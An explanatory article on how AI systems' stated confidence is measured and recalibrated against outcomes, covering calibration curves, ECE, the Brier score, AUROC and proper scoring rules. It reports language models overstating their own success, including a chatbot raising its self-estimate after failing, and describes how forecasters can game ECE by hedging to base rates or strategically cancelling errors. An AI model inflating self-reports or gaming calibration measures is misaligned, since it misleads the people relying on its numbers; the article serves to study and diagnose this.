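# Can a learning system be trusted to recalibrate its own confidence, and how is this checked against outcomes?

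## What does it mean for a system to correct its own confidence?

People and machines that make predictions often attach probabilities to them, such as a 70% chance of rain or a 90% chance that a diagnosis is right. They can later check how the predictions turned out and use that record to adjust the probabilities they state in future. Statisticians call this recalibration. It now matters for AI because AI systems make forecasts, answer questions and estimate their own chances of finishing a task, and the people who rely on them need to know how accurate these probabilities are. A correction can make the probabilities more accurate or make the system more confident in its mistakes, depending largely on where the correction comes from.

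Confidence here means the probability that a system states for a claim, or for its own answer being right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the experimental literature, starts from Bruno de Finetti's view that a probability is a degree of belief in a proposition whose truth is not yet known. On this view, there is no correct probability to compare with the forecaster's. If someone gives a 30% chance of rain in Denver tomorrow, neither rain nor a dry day proves them wrong. A forecaster's probabilities can be shown to be wrong only over many claims, for example if the forecaster gives 70% to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 prove true.

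A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. For example, about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% should be true. If fewer are true, the forecaster is overconfident, and if more are true, it is underconfident. A calibration curve plots how often claims are true at each level of stated confidence, so perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) points out that someone who gave the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day would be well calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

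### An analyst with a record

Suppose an AI analyst has made 1,000 forecasts about companies, elections and court cases, using only three levels of confidence, and all the outcomes are now known.

| Stated confidence | Forecasts | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| 70% | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 50% |

The 50% forecasts are exactly right as a group, and the 70% forecasts are a little too high. The analyst's highest forecasts are the furthest off, since they implied 270 successes and only 225 occurred. People are overconfident by about as much. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Fischhoff report in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* (1981) that when people assign a probability of 0.9 to their answers, typically 75% of those answers are correct.

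Today, an analyst like this would be a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write answers to questions. Developers can change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a rule scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

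When a language model writes "90%", it generates that figure the same way it generates the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, concludes that such a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they express it. That is probably too sweeping. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, and recovered a well-calibrated signal that the model's stated probability distorted. So a model may hold better information about its chances of being right than it reports. A client still sees only the reported number, so a correction has to fix that number.

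### The loop

Correcting confidence from experience takes five steps.

1. The analyst states a probability before anyone knows the outcome.
2. Someone, or some piece of software, records the claim and the number.
3. Once the facts are in, someone settles the question by deciding whether the event happened.
4. Someone groups the forecasts by stated confidence and compares each level with the frequency of success.
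5. The analyst adjusts the next number it states.

Forecasters need a record of their predictions because memory is unreliable. Before President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of various results, such as a meeting with Mao. Lichtenstein and colleagues recount that when the students were later asked to recall their answers, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events that occurred and understated those for events that did not. A forecaster who relies on memory will therefore underestimate how much needs correcting. Language models generally have no built-in way to track their past performance, according to *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), so the surrounding software has to keep the record and supply it to the model.

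Settling a forecast, or deciding whether the event happened, is often harder than it looks. In a year of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace of rain, less than a hundredth of an inch, as rain. With traces counted, their six-hour forecasts showed very good calibration, but their twelve-hour forecasts were too low. With traces left out, the six-hour forecasts were too high, and the twelve-hour forecasts showed very good calibration.

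Comparing confidence with outcomes also requires records, since people don't naturally sort past events by the probability they once gave them. Adjustment can then be as simple as using a conversion table. Dawid describes the usual suggestion that if it rained on only 20% of the days a forecaster gave a 30% chance, the user should read the next 30% as 20%. For the analyst, the table would turn 90% into 75%, turn 70% into 65% and leave 50% alone. A client can apply it without the analyst's knowledge. The system corrects *itself* when it applies the table before answering, reads its own record along with each new question, or goes through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on that record. If the analyst has learned to say 75% where it used to say 90%, and the client keeps lowering its figures, the correction is mistakenly applied twice.

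*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's stated confidence with its results, but does not go on to correct that confidence. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability of success for each. The same model family then worked on all of them until September 1. The researchers dropped eight problems that already had solutions, three that were not clear true-or-false questions, and two where the model's answer exploited a condition missing from the wording. On the remaining 87, the average stated chance was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but there were only nine.

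The model gave 17 problems a confidence of 75% or more, and four of them were successes (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician could therefore have used the ranking to decide where to spend effort. Some of the 87 problems shared a method of proof, so the sample is weaker evidence than 87 independent problems would be, but no plausible allowance for that explains the gap between the 54 successes predicted and the nine observed. Nobody in this study took the last step of giving the model this result and asking it for new estimates.

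### What feedback did for human forecasters

For decades, weather forecasters have stated a probability of rain, found out the next day whether it rained, and then stated another. The US National Weather Service has put probabilities on its rain forecasts since 1965, according to *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973). Murphy and Winkler also had two of the service's forecasters in Denver name temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the day's high or low. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the true temperature 45% of the time and the 75% ranges 73% of the time. In Weather Bureau data for 1967–68, with more than 16,800 rain forecasts used for each calibration curve, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency of rain was three percentage points for the nearest forecast period.

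People who answer general-knowledge questions do much worse. In one experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, 40 students at the US Defense Intelligence School answered questions such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970, and were substantially overconfident. Other groups answering different questions produced very similar calibration curves.

Daily feedback is only one possible explanation for the difference. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as further groups who get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence, but these people, unlike the quiz-takers, are also experts who face the same sort of question again and again. Better evidence on the effect of feedback comes from a small training experiment that Adams and Adams published in 1958. Fourteen people judged whether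 pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and saw their own calibration curve after each of five sessions. The gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller on the last day than on the first for 13 of them, and it fell by an average of 48% across the group. It grew by 36% among six others, who saw only a count of their responses.

Feedback did not guarantee good calibration, even among professionals. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain across most of the probability scale, even though they could see the outcomes. Perhaps they did so because the public forgives a false forecast of rain more readily than rain that wasn't forecast. If so, the forecasters lacked a reason to state the probability they actually believed.

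### Where the correction comes from

Whether it rains does not depend on what the forecaster thinks, so the weather is an independent check on a rain forecast. Other corrections lack that independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. She ought to become less sure, and she can then re-check her work or ask a colleague. Re-checking relies on the same tired judgement that produced the diagnosis. The colleague's judgement is fresh but may also be mistaken. Only a later test that shows whether there was a clot would count as an outcome.

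A system's confidence in its forecasts can change because outcomes show that only 75% of its "90%" forecasts came true, because another judge (a human reviewer or a second model) thinks 90% is too high, or because the system reconsiders its own reasoning. Outcomes are the best of these sources but often the slowest, since a forecast about an event ten years away can't be checked yet. Another judge can respond at once, but adds little if it shares the system's blind spots, as a copy of the same model may well do. The system's own judgement is easy to get and always available, but it is the least constrained by the facts.

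An experiment on chatbots of the ChatGPT-4 generation shows how unreliable that last source can be. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel reports that the psychologist Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and four language models to estimate their scores before and after a task. Afterwards, people tended to lower their estimates towards their true scores, but the models did not. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified more than 14.

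Newer systems revise their forecasts as they gather evidence, but a rise in confidence is still weak evidence that the forecasts have improved. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), one forecasting model's average confidence on 229 questions rose from 69.8% to 74.9% during its research, while its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183. The Brier score is the average squared distance between stated confidence and outcome, so lower is better. On another set of questions, the forecasts improved while confidence hardly changed. Distinguishing the two cases required checking the forecasts against the outcomes.

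In practice, these sources can be combined. In the conjecture study, the model supplied its own estimates, a separate instance of the model checked each claimed solution, and Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically, confirmed the result. Lean certifies only the formal statement it receives, so Khaitan and colleagues used another model to translate each formal statement back into English and a further one to compare the translation with the original conjecture. The outcomes are solid, but they depend partly on these models' judgment.

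### What there is to trust

The recalibrated analyst's numbers match past frequencies, but this is little evidence that a client should trust them. The conversion table that turns 90% into 75% was built from the analyst's 1,000 old forecasts, so the corrected figures fit those forecasts perfectly.

More often the client wants to know whether stated confidence will keep matching outcomes. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that anyone who recalibrates a forecaster has to be confident that future questions will be as difficult as past ones, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When the psychologist Stuart Oskamp had students and clinicians judge from personality profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases, all his groups were overconfident overall. On the easy profiles, however, they were right 87% of the time with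 an average confidence of 83%. Lowering their confidence on every profile would have made them more underconfident on the easy ones.

The same caution applies to language models, because good calibration on football is very little evidence of good calibration in mathematics. The match probabilities in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), averaged over seven model versions, broadly followed the observed frequencies of football results, but the estimates in the conjecture study were far too high.

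Trust can also mean that somebody would notice if the analyst's stated confidence stopped matching outcomes. Suppose the analyst moves to a new market, where its corrected "75%" forecasts come true only 60% of the time. After 20 of them, the client should expect about 12 successes instead of 15, but a perfectly calibrated analyst would get 12 or fewer about one time in ten. A larger sample can still miss the problem. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention preliminary simulations of a forecaster who says 20% where 35% would be right and 80% where 70% would be right. On a test of 100 questions, she can have as much as a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. And if the analyst itself decides which of its forecasts came true, the failures may never be recorded.

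## How is calibration measured, and what do the measures miss?

Measuring calibration requires knowing, for every answer, the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Correctness is easy to check for a maths problem or a multiple-choice question, and much harder for an essay. Most tests of AI systems already supply both pieces of information, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, but developers rarely publish the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

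### From a curve to a number

The AI analyst's calibration curve has three points. Its 90% forecasts came true 75% of the time, its 70% forecasts 65% of the time, and its 50% forecasts 50% of the time. Curves are hard to compare across many systems, so researchers usually reduce each one to a single number.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between confidence and frequency, with each confidence level weighted by how often the forecaster uses it. The analyst's gaps are 15, 5 and 0 percentage points, and the three levels account for 30%, 40% and 30% of its forecasts. Its ECE is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

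The calibration score, K, squares each gap before averaging, which gives 0.3 × 0.0225 + 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.00775. Squaring makes large gaps count for more, so the 90% level contributes 69% of the analyst's ECE but 87% of the analyst's K. Both measures are zero for a perfectly calibrated record, and both depend only on how many forecasts at each level came true, not on which ones.

### The Brier score and its two parts

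The Brier score, B, compares each forecast with its own outcome. A 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the total if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Dividing the analyst's total by its 1,000 forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.230.

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, use a standard result that splits this score into K and a second part, the refinement score R. Take one level, where the forecaster says *p* and the events happen with frequency *f*. Let *y* be 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The error of a single forecast, *y* − *p*, equals (*y* − *f*) + (*f* − *p*), and its square is

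(*y* − *p*)² = (*y* − *f*)² + 2(*y* − *f*)(*f* − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

When we average over all the forecasts at that level, the middle term disappears, because *f* is the average of *y* and so the differences *y* − *f* cancel out. The last term is the squared gap that goes into K. The first term averages to *f*(1 − *f*), the variance of the outcomes at that level. This variance is 0 if all the events happened or none did, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half of them happened. R is the average of this variance over all levels, weighted by how often each level is used, so B = K + R.

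| Stated confidence | Share of forecasts | Gap | Squared gap | Variance of outcomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.2100 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2300 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Weighted average | | 0.065 (ECE) | 0.00775 (K) | 0.22225 (R) | 0.23000 (B) |

Whether 0.230 is a good score depends on how predictable the events were, so it has to be compared with a baseline. Of the analyst's 1,000 events, 635 happened. Someone who knew only this overall frequency and said 63.5% every time would have scored 0.635 × 0.365 = 0.2318. The analyst researched companies, elections and court cases, but its score is only slightly better.

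The constant is also perfectly calibrated on this record, with a K and an ECE of zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a system can bring its ECE towards zero this way, by stating its overall accuracy for every answer.

The analyst's conversion table reduces K to zero but leaves R unchanged, because the same forecasts still share a level. Foster and Hart show that R is the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of the levels can reach, so no conversion table could have brought the analyst's score below 0.22225, about 4% better than the constant. The client could have reached that score only once the frequencies were known. The remaining error arises because the analyst gave the same number to events that happened and events that didn't.

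### Two forecasters of rain

Foster and Hart illustrate the difference with a place where it rains every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast. But the first has a Brier score of 0, while the second has a score of 0.25, all of it from R, because the second's forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

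Foster and Hart also mention forecasts of 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. These are badly calibrated, because it rains on every "75%" day and on no "25%" day, and K is 0.0625. R is zero, however, so the Brier score is also 0.0625, a quarter of the score of the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. A client who had a record of these forecasts could make them perfect by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%. Rereading the constant 50% forecast would not help in this way, because it is the same on rainy and dry days. Foster and Hart therefore conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

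### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, counting a tie as half a win. A score of 1 means that correct predictions always have higher confidence than incorrect ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

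The forecaster who always says 50% has an AUROC of 0.5, while the one who says 100% or 0% and the one who says 75% or 25% both have an AUROC of 1. The analyst's AUROC is about 0.61. If you pair each of the analyst's 635 events that happened with each of the 365 that didn't, the event that happened has the higher forecast in 45% of pairs and the same forecast in another 33%.

Recalibration does not change this figure, because the corrected forecasts of 75%, 65% and 50% are in the same order as the old ones, so every bet has the same result. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states the general rule that a recalibration which preserves order cannot improve AUROC. Strictly, the rule holds only if different levels stay different, since merging two levels that were in the wrong order can raise AUROC a little. Swapping them would raise it more. But even the best table gives the same new number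 to every forecast that had the same old number, so it cannot separate the analyst's 225 successful "90%" forecasts from the 75 failures. That would take more information about the events themselves.

A system that uses its confidence to decide which questions to answer can be well calibrated and still withhold many correct answers, if its confidence discriminates poorly between right and wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The AUROCs they found in the literature on factual questions were mostly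 between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses depend on the distribution of confidence they simulated, so another model with the same AUROC could lose more or fewer correct answers.

### Luck and small samples

Only 75% of a perfectly calibrated analyst's "90%" forecasts could come true through bad luck. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves the observed frequency. For *n* independent forecasts at confidence *p*, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

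With 300 forecasts at 90%, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. The analyst's gap of 15 points is about 8.7 times as large, which practically rules out luck. With 20 forecasts, the standard error is 6.7 points, so the same gap is only about 2.2 standard errors. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 4% of the time, so a client who checked a few dozen such forecasters should expect one or two to look this bad. The analyst's result at the 70% level is no more conclusive, despite its 400 forecasts, because the gap there is only 5 points, which is also about 2.2 standard errors. An audit therefore needs more cases to detect a smaller gap.

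These calculations assume the forecasts are independent. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, argues that calibration curves are useless for recalibration unless one considers how the questions are connected. Suppose the analyst's 300 forecasts at 90% fell into 20 groups of 15, each group about the consequences of a single election, and the forecasts in each group either all came true or all failed. The client would then have 20 independent cases instead of 300, and the evidence of overconfidence would shrink from 8.7 standard errors to 2.2.

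Chance also pushes ECE upward, because ECE ignores the sign of each gap and so chance errors at different levels can't cancel. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will nearly always have a positive ECE. A perfectly calibrated analyst with 1,000 forecasts, spread over the three levels as before, would have an average ECE of about 0.018. With only 100 forecasts, the average would be nearly 0.06, almost as high as the real analyst's 0.065.

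*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect on real data, reporting the ECE for random subsets of WinoBias, a set of 771 sentences that test language models for gender bias. The average ECE was 0.263 for subsets of 50 sentences and 0.240 for subsets of 500. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, partly because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 sentences overlap heavily. The average was only modestly higher for the smaller subsets, probably because the model's real errors were large enough to outweigh the noise. For a nearly calibrated system, noise can make up most of the measured ECE.

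### The trouble with bins

The analyst uses only three numbers, so each level has plenty of forecasts. But a system that states 71.3% for one claim and 71.8% for the next may never use the same number twice. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a forecaster states the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds. Each level then holds one forecast, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1 and always differs from the forecast by at least one third. The forecaster could bring its ECE close to zero by misreporting every probability as 50%.

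Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping nearby forecasts into bins, such as everything from 70% to 80%. The choice of bins affects the result, and wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half the forecasts in the 70–80% bin are 72% and come true 85% of the time, and the other half are 78% and come true 65% of the time. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 75%, so the bin shows no error, though every forecast in it is off by 13 percentage points.

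Narrow bins hold fewer cases and add more noise. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With *n* forecasts in *m* bins of equal width, the measured calibration score averages about *m*/(6*n*) instead of zero. For 100 forecasts in ten bins, this is 0.017, more than twice the analyst's K. Doubling the number of bins would double this false error. According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), bins with equal numbers of cases are less biased than bins of equal width, but someone still has to choose how many to use.

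Language models complicate measurement further because they mostly give round numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. These answers account for about 0.14 of its ECE of 0.15. The ECE of such a model contains little information about calibration on the rest of the scale, where most bins are nearly empty.

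Larger samples help, but Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that, for any method of estimating calibration error and any amount of data, some pattern of outcomes makes the method's average estimate substantially wrong. An estimate therefore has to assume something about how often claims come true at different confidence levels, for example that claims at 71.3% come true about as often as claims at 71.8%. This is usually reasonable, but it can't be proved from the forecasts alone.

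Chatterjee and Barber's measure doesn't use bins. It sorts the forecasts by stated confidence, multiplies each forecast's error by its neighbour's, and averages the products. For a calibrated forecaster, positive and negative products cancel. For the analyst's "90%" forecasts, the errors average −0.15, so the products average about 0.0225, which is the squared gap. They tested the measure on four models that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive. It came closer than binning to a reference value from 50,000 reviews, and the binned results depended heavily on the number of bins.

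In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a recalibration to one part of the record and estimate calibration error on held-out forecasts. For each forecast, they note whether the recalibration would move it up or down, then measure how far the outcome lies from the forecast in that direction. If the recalibration has only fitted noise, its directions will often be wrong, which lowers the estimate. They tested this on 176 models, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method.

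On average, the new estimate is a lower bound on the true calibration error. A high value is therefore good evidence that a system is miscalibrated, but a low value doesn't establish that it is calibrated. That requires an upper bound. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) derives some upper bounds, assuming the calibration curve is reasonably smooth or doesn't swing up and down too much.

### Errors that disappear in the average

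Even an exact ECE is an average, so a rare disaster hardly affects it. *Beyond ECE* (2026) shows that a set of *N* answers can include a wrong answer given with near certainty and still have an ECE below 1/*N*. A model that gives 1,000 medical answers could recommend a fatal dose in one of them, with near certainty, and still have an ECE below 0.001. The Brier score is little better, since each of the 1,000 forecasts can add at most 0.001 to it.

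Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose that half of the analyst's 300 forecasts at 50% concern companies and came true 70% of the time, while the other half concern court cases and came true 30% of the time. The forecasts still look perfect as a group, so the calibration curve would be the same and the conversion table would still leave 50% unchanged. A client who cared only about court cases would be relying on forecasts 20 points too high. Correcting the two groups separately would lower the analyst's overall Brier score by 0.012, more than the 0.00775 available from the conversion table.

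One response is to require calibration within each group as well as overall. Statisticians call this multicalibration, and *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to scores for the reliability of language models' answers. The groups may overlap, so a question can count as both medical and long. Each group has fewer cases than the full set, which makes its calibration harder to measure precisely. If the analyst's 1,000 forecasts were spread evenly over 20 subjects and three levels of confidence, each combination would have about 17 forecasts, and the standard error at 90% would be about 7 percentage points.

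Multicalibration also requires someone to name the groups in advance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for groups that nobody had named. They trained a program to place questions near each other if a model made similar calibration errors on them, and then averaged the errors within each neighbourhood. They applied this to 12 language models on four sets of questions, making 48 combinations. In each combination, the program found one overconfident group and one underconfident group. In 18 of the 48, the worse calibrated group had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the overall figure, and that group contained 41% of the test questions on average. All 12 were base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, so the pattern may differ in the chatbots that people use.

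Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also compared ways of correcting the errors. Two standard methods that adjust confidence without regard to the question improved calibration overall, but often worsened it on questions where the models were already well calibrated. A correction that accounted for the question reduced the error in both the overconfident and underconfident groups without harming the rest.

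## Which scoring rules reward honest confidence?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a reward or a penalty. An analyst paid by score, or a model trained on one, does best by stating whichever probability has the best expected score. Under some rules, that differs from the forecaster's real probability. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she actually holds. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call it strictly proper if no other probability does equally well.

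Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe, because the expected score is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their own probabilities. This holds even when the belief is inaccurate. A forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely expects the best score from reporting 90%, even if the correct probability is 75%.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic rule

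Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. The Brier penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Her report has no effect on the first term. The second term is zero if she reports *p* and positive otherwise, so only an honest report minimizes her expected penalty, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. The algebra is the same as in the split into K and R, with her belief in place of the observed frequency. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of someone who believes an event has a 60% chance. She expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 60% and 0.2425 if she reports 65%, so a small misstatement raises her expected penalty only slightly.

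The logarithmic rule looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the penalty is minus its natural logarithm. The expected penalty is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

and its slope as *q* changes is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)). The slope is negative while *q* is below *p* and positive once *q* is above it, so the penalty is again lowest at *q* = *p*.

Both rules reward honesty, but they punish confident errors very differently.

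| Confidence in a claim that proves false | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.99% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The rules also differ in how they penalize exaggeration. Under the Brier score, overstating a belief by nine percentage points adds 0.0081 to the expected penalty anywhere on the scale. Under the logarithmic rule, saying 59% instead of 50% adds 0.016, while saying 99% instead of 90% adds 0.144, almost nine times as much.

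The better scoring rule depends on how the client uses the forecasts. A client who invests only when the chance of success exceeds some threshold loses money if the forecast falls on the wrong side of it. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that nearly every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted total of such losses over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights the thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule gives more weight to those near 0 and 1, so it suits clients who act only on near-certainty, such as a hospital that lets a model recommend doses.

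An infinite penalty is awkward because one mistaken "100%" would outweigh any number of good forecasts. One remedy is to count any probability below 0.001 given to the actual outcome as 0.001. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, proves that this makes the rule improper. For example, a forecaster who believes an event is 99.8% likely expects a penalty of 0.0144 for saying so and only 0.0138 for claiming certainty. It is safer to limit the report, treating "100%" as 99.9% whether or not the event happens, so that claiming certainty gains nothing. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) limits reports in this way, but only those within a millionth of 0 or 1.

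### Scores that reward exaggeration

A natural-looking alternative scores a forecast as 1 − |outcome − *q*|, where *q* is the reported probability and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A forecaster who believes a claim is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she reports 100%, she scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so she expects 0.70. In general, if she believes the probability is *p*, her expected score is (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*. This is a straight line in *q*, so she maximizes her expected score by reporting 100% if *p* is above 0.5 and 0% if it is below.

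Accuracy, the share of claims on which the forecaster gave the correct answer more than a 50% chance, isn't strictly proper either. It scores forecasts of 51% and 99% the same, whether the claim turns out true or false.

Offering a prize can weaken the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football forecasting tournaments in the mathematics department at York, where everyone submits probabilities for each match. If only the winner gets a prize, someone in third place with a few matches left should bluff, because honest forecasts will probably leave her third. MacKay, who was leading the first tournament near the end, instead submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He concludes that a forecaster's bonus should be proportional to the score, with no threshold, and that players should submit all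 their forecasts in advance. A leaderboard of AI models on which only first place matters creates the same incentive to bluff.

A rule that scores only confidence can reward deliberately wrong answers, since a model that gives them with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. This is one reason to combine the Brier score with a reward for correct answers, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does in training.

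### When the base rate beats the truth

The Brier score is proper as a whole, but its calibration part and ECE are not. Suppose an analyst knows that one claim has an 80% chance of being true and another, independent claim has a 20% chance. The analyst can state those figures or give the average, 50%, for both. With only two claims, the ECE of each strategy is easy to calculate for every possible result.

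| What proves true | Probability | ECE of 80% and 20% | ECE of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the likely claim | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only the unlikely claim | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Neither claim | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected value | | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Saying 50% twice halves the expected error and never gives a larger error than the honest forecasts, whatever the outcomes. The Brier score correctly ranks the honest forecasts as better, with an expected score of 0.16 compared with 0.25 for the 50% forecasts.

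More data shrinks the constant forecast's advantage but doesn't remove it. With 50 claims of each kind, the expected ECE is about 0.045 for honest forecasts and 0.032 for a constant 50%, because chance errors at the honest analyst's two confidence levels can't cancel. Hartline and colleagues prove that, under ECE and several more refined measures, replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts never increases the measured error.

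Seidenfeld raised the philosophical version of this objection in 1985. He argued that scoring calibration over a short run gives forecasters a reason to hedge, by ignoring part of their evidence and relying on the more predictable frequency in a larger group of cases. The analyst does this when it treats its two claims as members of one group, half of which will be true. Seidenfeld also thought that calibration would not be a useful standard over a longer run. A coherent forecaster, whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, is almost sure that she will be calibrated in the long run if she learns the outcomes as she goes. This holds for every coherent forecaster, so long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

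The short-run objection is right about using calibration as a target, but it does less damage to using calibration as a diagnosis. If the analyst made its 1,000 forecasts without knowing that their expected calibration error (ECE) would be measured, the shortfall at 90% is still good evidence of overconfidence. The objection applies once the analyst's pay or training depends on the ECE.

### Cancelling earlier errors

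A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can cheat more subtly. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of events in groups of three. The first event in each group is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always does. The forecaster knows this, so honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 groups the coin probably won't land heads exactly 50 times, and honest forecasts have an average ECE of about 0.013.

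A strategic forecaster also starts each group with 50%. If the coin lands heads, she says 50% again for the second event, which she knows won't happen. If it lands tails, she says 50% for the third event, which she knows will happen. Every group then contains one success and one failure at 50%, and her ECE is exactly zero. Her forecasts are much less useful, and her Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

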